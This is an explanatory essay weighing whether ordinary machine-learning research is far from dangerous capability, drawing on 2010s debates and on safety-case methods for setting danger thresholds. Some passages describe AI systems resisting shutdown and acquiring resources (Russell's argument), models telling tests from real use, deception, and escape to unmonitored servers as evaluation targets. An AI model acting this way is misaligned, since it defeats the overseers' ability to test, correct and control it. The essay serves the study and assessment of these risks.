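# Whether machine-learning research outside safety groups is close enough to danger to need special attention

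## The research in question and the kinds of concern

In machine learning, a program learns a skill from data or practice, whereas older software followed rules written by a programmer. Most machine-learning researchers work on something other than safety. In the 2010s, they typically worked on image recognition, translation and games. Many of them thought this work was too far from producing any dangerous ability to worry about. Others replied that it could become dangerous quickly, or that nobody could measure well how close it was. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of how those systems learned and where they failed, how today's models differ, who does the research, and what harm people fear from it.

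A safety group is a team whose stated purpose is to make AI systems safe or to measure their dangers. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) defines the field these teams work in as research that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, with an emphasis on long-term and rare risks. It names four problems: robustness (withstanding attacks and unusual situations), monitoring (detecting misuse and unexpected behaviour), alignment (building models that pursue human values safely) and systemic safety (using machine learning against wider risks, such as cyberattacks). Researchers outside safety groups also study robustness as ordinary engineering, so a team's topic alone does not make it a safety group.

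### How the systems of the 2010s learned

The image, translation and game systems relevant here all used deep learning. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by an international panel of experts, describes how it works. Data pass through layers of simple connected units, and each connection has a strength, called a weight. When the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the error smaller, and repeats this over a very large number of examples. In an image network, the early layers come to detect edges and basic shapes, and the deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. The image, translation and game systems differed in where the correction came from.

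Image classifiers learned from labels that people had supplied. The best-known source of labels was ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted under nouns, which had a yearly contest from 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the contest worked. The organisers collected photographs from Flickr and search engines, had crowd workers check what each one showed, and released more than a million of them, each with one label from a list of 1,000. Contestants trained their networks on these and then ran them on new photographs whose labels the organisers withheld. A server scored the answers.

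That arrangement is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare systems. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of such tests, compares this one to a closed-book exam. The benchmark's most quoted measure counts an answer as right if the true label is among the network's five best guesses. *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence with application to AI safety problem* (Shakirov, 2016) reports that the error on that measure fell from 25.8% in 2011 to 3.6% in 2015.

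A network with a score like that could still only pick a label from the list of 1,000 categories. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), 118 of those categories are breeds of dog and only three are kinds of person (groom, baseball player and scuba diver). Shown a surgeon at work, the network would have to choose one of the 1,000 labels, and it could not describe the scene or answer a question about it.

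Image classifiers could also fail on familiar objects. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) took 3D models of 30 objects from road traffic and showed pictures of them to Inception-v3, a widely used Google classifier. From ordinary angles it named 83% correctly. When the team rotated and moved the objects at random, the median success rate per object fell to about 3%, and the classifier misidentified a school bus that had tipped over. Random placement is a harsh test, since it includes views that photographers rarely take, and the correct answers clustered where the object was close to the camera. But later networks had the same weakness. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) reports that the accuracy of 38 later classifiers dropped by 14.5% to 45.5% between usual and unusual poses.

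A translation system took its corrections from human translations. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, trained theirs for English to French on 36 million pairs of sentences. One part of the network turned the English sentence into lists of numbers, and another part produced the French one piece at a time, giving a probability to every possible next piece. For a source sentence X and a translation Y made of pieces y₁ to yₘ, the probability of the whole translation is the product of the steps:

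P(Y | X) = P(y₁ | X) × P(y₂ | y₁, X) × … × P(yₘ | y₁, …, yₘ₋₁, X)

Training adjusted the weights so that the translations people had written became more probable. In side-by-side ratings by bilingual judges, the new system made about 60% fewer errors than Google's previous one on several language pairs.

Training the basic English–French model took about six days on 96 graphics chips. Researchers call the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model its training compute, and count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Training compute grows with the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run, and can be used to roughly compare the scale of otherwise dissimilar projects.

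A translation system could fail without any sign of trouble on text unlike the kind it had learned from. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) trained separate German–English systems on law, medicine, computing, the Koran and film subtitles, and tested each on all five. The medical system scored 39.4 on medical text and 3.9 on law using BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation (higher is better). It translated the German for "Look around you" as the title of a European Medicines Agency work programme, while the computing system produced "Switches to paused". In *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019) confirmed that output in unfamiliar domains was mostly fluent and often had nothing to do with the source.

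Koehn and Knowles also trained one system on all five collections together. It scored slightly lower on law than the system trained only on law (30.5 against 31.1), higher on medicine than the medical system (45.1 against 39.4), and lower on computing than the computing system. Much of the specialized systems' narrowness therefore came from the limited range of their training data.

A game-playing agent had neither labels nor model answers. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave a network the last four frames of an Atari video game and had it estimate, for each possible joystick action, the total future reward that would follow. Reward meant a change in the score. The agent usually took the action with the highest estimate and now and then a random one, so as to try things out. After each move, training pulled the estimate towards

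r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, Q(s′, a′) is the network's own estimate for action a′ on the next screen s′, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Over millions of frames the estimates improved, and the play with them. With the same design and settings for seven games, the agent beat earlier methods on six and an expert human player on three. A version from 2015 passed human level on 29 of 49 games, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), and did badly where rewards were rare.

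Although the same design worked across games, a network trained on one game could not play another well, as *Learning to Play* (2026) notes. Even a cosmetic change to a game could make a trained network fail. Gamrian and Goldberg (2018), in *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, trained an agent with a later algorithm to score over 400 points at Breakout, a game of knocking out bricks with a ball. When they drew a rectangle or a few lines in the background, it scored 3 points at most. Further training on the altered game took at least as long as training from scratch. They got the scores back to 300 or more by adding a second network that redrew each altered frame to look like the original, so the agent had kept its strategy and only failed to recognise the altered screen. *Schema Networks* (2017) describes similar failures of the same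 algorithm when the experimenters moved the paddle or put a wall in the middle.

### What a general-purpose model adds

Bengio and colleagues define general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks, whereas a specialised system serves one function or domain. To build the language models that now dominate the field, developers begin with pretraining, in which they train a network on a very large, mixed collection of text to predict each next piece from what came before. Google's translation network did much the same, but it also had a source sentence to translate. Because the collection includes statutes, program code, chemistry and conversation, one set of weights picks up patterns from all of them, so a user can ask for a translation, a summary or a program without anyone training a new network.

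A pretrained model continues text, which is different from answering a request well, so developers train it further. In one common method, people say which of two answers they prefer. The developer trains a second model to predict those preferences and uses its predictions as a reward. Another method works like the Atari scheme, with a test in place of the game score. It rewards successful attempts at tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or programs that must pass a set of tests.

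A reward of this kind improves whatever the check measures, which may differ from what people want. Wu and colleagues saw this in 2016 when they refined their translation system with a reward for matching the reference translation. The BLEU score rose from 40.35 to 41.16, while the human rating went from 4.46 to 4.44 out of 6. The human rating covered only 500 sentences, but they left the step out of their tests on Google's production data.

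Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from training after the initial stage and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. They estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, so last year's frontier model may be ordinary today. Frontier models are not equally good at everything. In evidence published before December 2025, leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but still miscount the objects in a picture.

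### Who does the research

Machine-learning research outside safety groups falls into three kinds. The first is capability work at frontier developers, such as the work that produced OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. Capability teams build the frontier models and try to make the next one better. Their models are general-purpose systems, and they have the chips and data to train them at full scale.

Researchers who study general methods look for techniques that improve learning or reasoning across many tasks. They work at universities and companies, and often test their ideas on small problems. The 2013 Atari project is an example. Each network it produced could play only one game, but the project's contribution was a way of learning from pixels and rewards that needed no adjustment between games. The transformer, the network design behind most leading models today, is another such contribution.

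Applied researchers use known methods to work on a particular problem. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016), a typical example, used existing kinds of image network to detect disease in medical scans. Findings from such work usually improve performance on one task and little else.

These categories fit individual pieces of work better than they fit people or employers. Google's translation system served a single application, but its engineers also found ways to train deeper networks and to run them with lower-precision arithmetic, and other teams could use both methods. Such work belongs partly under general methods, whatever the paper's title.

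### What people worry about

A capability is something a system can do, as shown by a test or by use. A dangerous capability is one that would let the system, or a person using it, cause severe harm. The concerns differ in how the harm would happen.

Misuse means that a person deliberately uses a system to help cause harm. Hendrycks and colleagues warned in 2021 that malicious actors might use machine learning for social manipulation, weapons research or cyberattacks. Some of this had happened by early 2026. Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups and state-linked attackers were using general-purpose AI in their operations. They also report that several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because the developers could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

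Loss of control means that a system operates outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. An Atari agent could hardly do this, since its only actions were 4 to 18 joystick moves. An AI agent that writes and runs software with little supervision can take a far wider range of actions. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. They also found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which could let a dangerous capability go unnoticed. Their evidence stops before December 2025, so their judgement doesn't cover models released since.

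The remaining concern is that AI speeds up AI development. If systems take over a growing share of the programming and experiments that go into their successors, each generation could arrive sooner than the last. Bengio and colleagues write that progress by 2030 could slow, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically, and they mention this as one way it could accelerate. The danger is indirect, because faster development would leave less time to notice the other dangers and prepare for them. Research that looks remote from misuse, such as a cheaper way to train networks, can directly affect how fast AI develops.

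Someone assessing a piece of research therefore has to ask several questions in order. What level of capability would be dangerous, and for which concern? How far are existing systems from that level? What does this research add? How quickly could others develop the remaining capability? And how much attention, from a checklist to a legal ban, do the answers justify?

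## The argument that ordinary research is far from danger, and the replies

In the 2010s, several prominent researchers said in public that work like theirs was a very long way from producing a dangerous system. They mostly said so in interviews, talks and blog posts. None of them wrote it out as a formal argument, but their statements fit together as four premises:

1. Present systems each do one well-specified task and fail on slight variations of it.
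2. A dangerous system would have to be general, or act on purposes of its own.
3. Nobody knows how to get from present systems to one like that.
4. Work on so distant a danger is unproductive now.

Anyone who accepts all of this has no reason to take special precautions over an image classifier or a translation system. The argument also depends on the assumption, which people rarely stated, that something nobody knows how to build must be a long way off. A person can agree with its claims about technology and still think preparation should start now, which was roughly the position of some of its best-known critics.

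### What researchers told a survey in 2016

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) provides some evidence of how common the view was. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, asked machine-learning researchers how far people's concerns about AI risk came from misunderstanding AI research, and what the main misunderstandings were. Of the 118 people who answered, 74 described a misunderstanding. One person sorted these descriptions into groups and another checked the sorting.

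Thirteen of the 74 (18%) wrote that people underestimate the distance to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do the full range of intellectual work people do. Ten (14%) wrote that people overestimate the state of the art in some other way, and nine (12%) that people underestimate how far systems are from general or open-ended tasks. One explanation could fall into several groups, so at most 32 of the 74 (43%) mentioned distance in any of these three ways, and the true number may be well below that. Fifteen percent objected to the idea that AI would control people or come into conflict with them, and 9% blamed fiction. Two people (3%) made the opposite complaint, that the public thinks strong AI is further off than it is.

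Katja Grace, who ran the survey with John Salvatier, suspected that the three groups about distance were really one view. As Grace (2017) reconstructed it, the impressive examples the public sees are a large fraction of what the systems can do. On this view, the systems often fail on slight variations and nobody knows how to make a general one, so human-level AI must be extremely far away. She called this reconstruction a guess, but she took the view seriously and tentatively concluded that general AI was probably further off than she had thought.

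But Grace also suspected that the researchers had misunderstood the disagreement. Her impression was that AI researchers often take it for granted that nobody should worry about something decades before it is likely to happen. When they meet someone who is worried, they therefore assume that this person expects dangerous AI soon, and they correct that forecast. The worried person may already agree with them about the timing. Grace called this impression weak, and the survey did not test it. Her impression fits with a remark in a Slate Star Codex blog post about the same survey that past research had found only a modest correlation between expecting AI soon and thinking it risky.

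The survey also asked about an argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. He describes a machine that makes good decisions in pursuit of the wrong objective. If the objective depends on only some of the variables that the machine can affect, the machine will often push some of the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. Russell adds that a sufficiently capable system will try to keep itself running and acquire resources, since both help it succeed at its task. Two thirds of the respondents called this at least a moderately important problem, but only a third thought it at least as valuable to work on as other problems in AI. If the same people answered both questions, at least about a third of them must have thought that the problem was important but that other work was more valuable. Nearly half of the researchers wanted society to give safety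 research a higher priority, and 11% wanted a lower one.

In 2016, many researchers seem to have accepted the danger in principle but doubted that it was worth their time yet.

### Narrow systems

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once ran MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, gave the most detailed account of why the narrowness of AI systems matters. Brooks (2017) observes that when a person says a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we assume the person also knows roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether anyone could eat one. An image-labelling system of the time could produce the same caption but could not answer those questions. Brooks thought that people kept making the mistake of seeing an AI system do one task and inferring that it had the broader competence of a person who could do that task. He added that each new problem needed its own training data, code for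 preparing the input and network structure.

*The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition* (Carmichael, 2016) reports that the Allen Institute for AI, then headed by Oren Etzioni, offered $50,000 for a program that could pass a New York science exam for eighth-graders. None of the 8,000 competing teams scored above 60%, even though they had to answer only the multiple-choice questions. Etzioni concluded that superhuman results on narrow tasks, such as playing Go or recognising speech, do not carry over to a broad range of tasks.

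This was largely right about the systems of 2016. That decade's classifiers, translators and Atari agents did fail on unfamiliar material, and critics of the distance argument mostly did not dispute it. The more interesting objection concerned the methods used to build the systems. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, compared two game-playing programs. People had mostly learned from Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of 1997, that chess could be won with techniques that did not generalise. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a Go champion in 2016, seemed to him to be a set of fairly general techniques applied to one game. DeepMind later used a version of the same approach for chess and shogi, which showed that the training method was less narrow than the programs it produced, though each of those was as narrow as Brooks said.

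The description is now out of date for frontier models. A single general-purpose model can caption the photograph and answer Brooks's questions about it. Such models still perform unevenly, but they can do far more than one thing.

### Whether danger needs a general system

Many people who argued that ordinary research is far from danger described the danger as a machine with bad intentions. In *The case against killer robots*, a 2015 interview in Splinter, Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese search company Baidu, said he saw no realistic path by which the software he worked on would "turn evil". He added that most of the people he talked to did not think the field was on a path to sentience or consciousness. Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who directed AI research at Facebook, said machines would have destructive drives only if people built them in.

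Russell's argument does not depend on a machine of that kind. He and Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, replied to Etzioni in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They locate the danger in an optimisation process more intelligent than the people who specified its objective, and trace the problem to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who described it in 1960. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), Russell answers LeCun by arguing that a machine will resist being switched off even if it has no fear of death, because it cannot achieve its objective once it is off.

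Brooks raised a different objection, that no program could be smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of a goal without understanding that it was causing problems for people. Russell accepts that such a program might well understand this, but he replies that understanding a harm does not give a machine a reason to avoid it if avoiding that harm is not part of its objective. A better self-driving car, for example, still goes to whatever address its passenger enters. This seems a good answer to Brooks, though it leaves open whether developers would build a machine with so simple an objective.

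Loss of control would still require broad ability. To keep people from switching it off, a system would need knowledge of people and switches and the ability to act on it, which an Atari agent lacks. So the premise that danger requires generality or independent action is roughly right for loss of control, as long as those terms are not taken to mean consciousness or malice.

The argument is much weaker for misuse, where a person supplies the purpose. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning and later the lead author of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, told Knight (2016) in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* that he worried less about computers taking over than about misuse, such as military applications and manipulative advertising. He accepted that AGI was far away and thought the public greatly overestimated progress in AI, but he still wanted society to discuss these uses.

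### Whether an unknown route must be a long one

People who made the distance argument named specific gaps. Ng noted that English–Chinese translation systems had processed far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet still translated worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He inferred that human learning works very differently and that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. Bengio told Knight that machines learned slowly, from millions of examples that people had to label. Animals and people don't learn that way, so the field was "missing something big". He also said machines were still far from being able to read a paragraph and give a reasonable answer to any question about it, which he proposed as a test of language understanding. Brooks, writing about machines that might improve themselves, noted that no program understood a page of code as well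 as a student one month into a first programming course.

These observations show that nobody could build a general system in 2016 or 2017, but not how long it would take to find out how. Ng came close to saying this himself in a Quora answer, *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*. He wrote that most of the value of deep learning came from labelled data, that his group and others hoped for a breakthrough in learning without labels, and that nobody could predict when one would come. If so, nobody could be confident that it was far off.

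In 2017, Yudkowsky argued that not knowing how to build AGI doesn't show that it is a long way off. He thought experts who called it distant were mainly reporting how hard the problem felt with the tools of that year. They didn't know how to build AGI, their daily work was laborious, and they saw their own systems make stupid mistakes. All of this could be true fifty years before a breakthrough or two years before one, so it is little evidence of which applies. He also argued that progress depends on the people who know most, while a typical researcher judges from typical knowledge. He added that tools improve, estimating that one graduate student could do in a week anything the whole field had been able to do with neural networks about five years earlier. He based this rough estimate on his own impression and some replies on Twitter.

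He supported the argument with cases from history. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he supervised the first one. Dafoe and Russell use a similar case. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and within a day Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction.

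These stories are good evidence that experts have been confidently pessimistic shortly before success. They are poor evidence that such forecasts are usually wrong, because people retell the failures and nobody collects the cases in which an expert said "fifty years" and was right. Yudkowsky's argument needs only the first claim, and he accepts that such forecasts are sometimes correct. Brooks has examples that point the other way. A driverless van covered 20 kilometres of German motorway at 90 kilometres an hour in 1987, but thirty years later no company had put such vehicles into general use. He also notes that AI fell short of people's expectations in the 1960s and again in the 1980s.

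There was also more warning in the nuclear cases than short accounts suggest. Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, but a working reactor came nine years later, after the discovery of fission, which neither he nor Rutherford had foreseen. Fermi was 90% confident that there would be no chain reaction, but a 10% chance of something that could lead to an atomic bomb is a strong reason to prepare, even for someone who accepted his estimate.

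The 2016 survey gives better support for doubting experts' estimates of how far off advanced AI is. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer for a 50% chance was 40 years. It asked others when machines could fully automate every occupation, after asking about several particular jobs, and the median was 90 years. A machine that could do every task could presumably also do every job, so the second date should not come later than the first. The answers are weak evidence because they changed by fifty years with the wording of the question.

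Yudkowsky's most disputed claim is that there will never be an agreed sign of danger. He compared the situation to a room filling with smoke, where people stay seated because nobody wants to seem frightened. A fire alarm gets them out because everyone hears it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. For AGI he expected plenty of warning signs but no alarm, since people could always explain away any achievement as easier than it had looked. Etzioni later proposed some signs, which the Effective Altruism Forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni* lists as fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, programs that formulate their own learning problems, and limited versions of the Turing test such as Winograd schemas. In these schemas, the reader must work out what a pronoun in a sentence refers to. Language models have since become good at them, and driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities.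 People still argue about whether the taxis count as fully self-driving and whether the schemas ever tested understanding, which fits Yudkowsky's prediction fairly well.

Progress on the missing ingredients also favours him. Pretraining needs no labels, because the text contains the right answer, and models trained this way can answer questions about a paragraph and explain a page of code. Ng's observation about translation is still true, because language models need vastly more text than a person does. Ng was right that they learn differently from people, but this has not limited them to narrow tasks.

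### Whether early work is wasted

In his most famous remark, Ng compared worrying about evil AI with worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He told Splinter that AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, too far away for him to know how to work on it productively. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he had no objection to committees studying the question but did not want to sit on one. But on Quora he went further, saying that fear of killer AI was already leading policymakers to misallocate resources.

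Russell replies that when to start preparing for a danger depends on how long a working precaution takes to develop, as well as on when the danger will arrive. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, he writes, people would not wait until 2068 to start on a defence, since nobody could say in advance how long it would take. He also thinks the comparison with Mars is misleading, because nobody is trying to move billions of people there, whereas companies and governments are spending heavily on more capable AI. A closer comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe.

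Etzioni's version of the premise relied on a poll. In March 2016, the main American association of AI researchers asked 193 of its fellows on his behalf when "superintelligence" would arrive. This is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that 80 fellows replied. None chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni treated 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few experts saw a threat to humanity.

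Dafoe and Russell pointed out that the poll had no question about whether AI was a threat. Russell had taken part and chosen "more than 25 years", so Etzioni was counting someone publicly worried about AI as evidence that experts weren't worried. Bostrom's case also did not depend on an early date. He had asked highly cited researchers about consequences in his own survey, and more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or extremely badly for humanity. Dafoe and Russell wrote that, by Etzioni's reasoning, people should also ignore climate change.

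In his published answer, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous researcher who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said that all three of them wanted to assess the risk from data and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom. He wrote that time would tell on the remaining disagreements, and did not explain why a danger more than 25 years away could wait. He and his critics may have disagreed less than the exchange suggests, since he told Carmichael that it was reasonable to think about harmful AI on a scale of 50 or 100 years.

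The economist Robin Hanson made a better case for waiting. According to Shah's summary of several interviews with people optimistic about AI safety, Hanson thought effort achieves far more once a problem is clear or a concrete design exists. He expected AGI to take something like centuries, and thought it worth having perhaps a hundred people follow the problem in the meantime. His argument for waiting directly answers Russell's point, because an early start gains little if precautions designed for the wrong kind of system are useless, however long the preparation takes. But it no longer supports waiting, because there are now many systems to study.

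Rohin Shah was a doctoral student at the Berkeley centre that Russell directs when AI Impacts interviewed him in August 2019 for *Conversation with Rohin Shah*. He very roughly put the chance of AGI within two decades at 50%, but thought it about 90% likely that AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from specialists in such risks. His main reason was that he expected progress to be gradual. AI systems would then fail in smaller ways before they could fail catastrophically, and researchers would notice and fix the underlying faults, because nobody wants to build a system that turns against its makers. Brooks had made a similar argument in 2017. He thought people would have plenty of practice dealing with less dangerous but unpleasant machines long before any machine wanted to destroy humanity.

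Shah's example was fairness. Once people noticed that machine-learning systems could treat some groups unfairly, a large amount of research followed, although companies kept using the systems. Shah thought they were right to, because the benefits outweighed the harm. That limits the example, because a company can reasonably keep a product in use while learning from a fault only if the fault does tolerable damage.

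He said his view could fail if progress came in a sudden jump. In that case he put the chance of catastrophe at about 70%, though he said he was very unsure what such a world would look like. He also expected critics to doubt that researchers would fix the real fault. One reader of his summary did, writing that the culture of machine learning was to apply random fixes until something seemed to work. Wu and colleagues had done better than this with the reward that raised only their BLEU score. But they could compare the score with human ratings, and a misleading score would be harder to spot in a system that behaved differently when tested.

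Shah said he would be very surprised if systems became capable of catastrophic deception before anyone had caught a smaller case. As he would have predicted, people noticed that models were getting better at telling tests from real use, but that ability makes later warnings less reliable. Whether or not he is right, his optimism does not support leaving ordinary research alone, because he was counting on ordinary researchers to see the warnings and act on them.

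### The argument since ChatGPT

Bengio has since changed his mind. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), he writes that before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, he and most other AI researchers had not expected such abilities for decades. In a later talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said that he had known some of the safety arguments for years but did not take them seriously until he began to think about what AI might mean for his children and grandchild. His change of mind proves little about the danger. His admission about the forecast is stronger evidence, because he badly misjudged how far off these abilities were in 2016, when he was one of the people best placed to judge.

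ChatGPT was also the nearest thing so far to the alarm that Yudkowsky said would never come. It changed the views of Bengio and several other leading researchers, but not those of LeCun, with whom Bengio says he has had many debates. Bengio tells those who still think AGI is decades away that nobody can be sure of this, and that laws, regulators and treaties take years or decades to set up.

Sublime (2024) makes a newer version of the claim that current methods lack something essential. In *The AI Race*, a paper in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, he argues that deep neural networks are a poor basis for AGI. He expects an AGI to have, among other things, adaptability to new situations, common sense, and a long-term memory of the problems it has met and how it solved them. He gives the example of AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that beat professional players at the strategy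 game *StarCraft II*. An early version could play only one of the game's three sides, and only on maps it had practised on, whereas even a weak human player can cope with a new map. The example is fair, but AlphaStar was a specialised agent from 2019, so it is better evidence about that older kind of system than about language models.

LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus still argue that language models alone will not reach human-level intelligence. They may be right, but this is less reassuring than it was in 2016, because the systems that supposedly lack an essential ingredient can already do a great deal. Sublime believes AGI is far away, but still concludes that there is a threat, which lies in the uses and limitations of present models and in the lack of regulation.

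Another argument is that society takes up new technology slowly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2025 that AI's effects would spread over decades, because organisations have to change before they can use it. Brooks made a similar point in 2017, having seen factories running personal computers with software from 1990, and new factories controlled by a kind of device introduced in 1968. This is a good reason to expect delays wherever a careful organisation must decide to adopt a system, but it gives little reason to expect them from criminals, or from AI developers, who can use their own models as soon as they have trained them.

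### Which research the argument still covers

Little of the original argument applies to capability teams at frontier developers. These teams build general models and increasingly train them to act with some independence. Their methods may still stall before human level, as LeCun and Marcus expect, but misuse does not require human-level ability in everything. Hanson's reason for waiting does not apply to these teams either, since they have a concrete system they can test.

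The argument never fit research on general methods well. An Atari network's narrowness is reassuring about that network, but the reach of the method behind it depends on what other systems use it. In 2016 Bengio said that learning without labels was one of the main things the field lacked, then told Knight that it was one of the main things his own laboratory worked on. He added that the work had no short-term applications. Ng also said his group was excited about this kind of learning. Both cited the lack of it as reassurance while trying to develop it. Researchers on general methods can still truthfully say they don't know whether their ideas will matter, but the narrowness of their experiments is not a reason to think the ideas won't.

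The argument is strongest for applied research. A network that detects disease in medical scans does one task and may do it badly on scans from another hospital. It could not escape anyone's control, and building it teaches people little about how to make a general system. A team building such a network would probably waste its time by preparing for superintelligence, much as Ng said. But applied researchers now often start from a general-purpose model, and the resulting tool can keep abilities unrelated to its task. Some narrow tasks are also dangerous in themselves, however far the system is from AGI.

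## Setting a danger threshold and measuring the distance to it

Most people in that argument were measuring the distance to AGI. That distance is a poor guide to when precautions are needed, because a system could help someone break into a company's network long before it could do the full range of intellectual work. It is more useful to pick a particular harm, work out which abilities a system would need to cause it, and test for them. A danger threshold is a stated level of capability at which extra precautions are due.

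### From a harm to a test

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how a developer could set a danger threshold and measure the distance to it. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in the setting where its developer wants to use it. Several British industries already use such arguments for other technology.

The developer starts with an unacceptable outcome, such as terrorists using a model to develop a biological weapon. A red team, whose job is to think like an attacker, then lists ways a user or the system itself could bring this about. For example, the terrorists might ask a chatbot for detailed instructions. Testing this directly would be dangerous, so the red team designs a proxy task, a safe task that the system should be able to do if it could carry out the plan. Here the proxy might be correctly answering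 more than half of a set of questions about bioweapon development.

Another of their examples is a system that earns money on the internet and copies itself until it has substantial resources. The proxy task is to use a browser to open an account on Mechanical Turk, a website for paid piecework. A system that can't do this is very unlikely to be able to support itself online, though one that can isn't necessarily dangerous, since almost anyone can open an account.

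Most serious harms require several abilities at once. To break into a well-defended network without help, a system must understand the goal, send commands to other computers, find a weakness, exploit it, and recover when an attempt fails. It will fail if it lacks any one of these, so the assessor can look for the requirement that the system is furthest from meeting. Suppose the harm requires a capability at level L, the system scores s on a test of that capability, and m is a margin for whatever the test may have missed. The system is too weak to cause the harm if, for at least one of the required capabilities,

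s + m < L

There is no common scale for doing this sum with real capabilities, and developers mostly state their thresholds in words. An assessor still has to estimate these quantities, however roughly. Misuse complicates the estimate, because a person can supply what the system lacks. A trained chemist may need only one missing piece of knowledge, so a model could be dangerous at a much lower level of capability than if it had to do everything itself.

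### The inability argument

Clymer and colleagues use the term "inability argument" for the claim that a system is safe because it could not do the harmful thing in any realistic setting, even if someone removed all its restrictions. They compare it to saying that a robber won't steal a diamond because the robber is an infant. Such an argument doesn't depend on the system's goals, its users' intentions or its safeguards.

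It also depends on several other assumptions. The red team must be about as good at thinking of plans as real attackers, and the proxy tasks must be necessary for those plans. The system must fail the tasks even after fine-tuning (further training) on demonstrations of people doing them, and that training must be good enough to bring out the ability if the system has it. Finally, the system must not gain the ability after release, either by learning or because somebody modifies it.

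A developer can rarely be certain of all this, so the strength of the argument depends on the margin. Clymer and colleagues think GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but they say it is hard to rule out that changes made after release could make it dangerous. People might, for instance, develop better scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools or work through a task in stages. They conclude that a developer must show a large margin before anyone can rely on the argument. GPT-2 was so far from being able to run a cyberattack that a moderate improvement from scaffolding would not have mattered. A much stronger model could fail the same final test by only a little, which would be far less reassuring.

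A single pass-or-fail test can't distinguish these cases. Clymer and colleagues therefore suggest testing models on easier versions of a dangerous task and on its separate components. If a model can't carry out an attack even in a simplified exercise, the gap between that exercise and a real attack gives some idea of how far the model is from the danger threshold.

They rate the inability argument as strong and practical, but expect it to stop working as systems improve. A system that could automate half of people's cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities on their list. In March 2024, they wrote that tests strongly suggested current systems could not develop biological weapons on their own, support themselves online or escape to an unmonitored server. By the end of 2026, developers of the leading models could no longer use the argument for cyberattacks.

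### The thresholds that developers use

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, sets a High threshold and a Critical threshold above it. Under the framework, a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity level in many hardened real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

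OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, as a precaution. In August it said that it could not rule out the Critical level for an unreleased model, Astra. In September it concluded that Astra had reached that level and needed stronger safeguards during development and before release, according to an announcement quoted by OODA Loop. The August statement is more relevant to the inability argument, because OpenAI could no longer show that Astra lacked the dangerous capability, though it had not yet decided that Astra had it. On a cautious reading, the extra precautions are due at that point.

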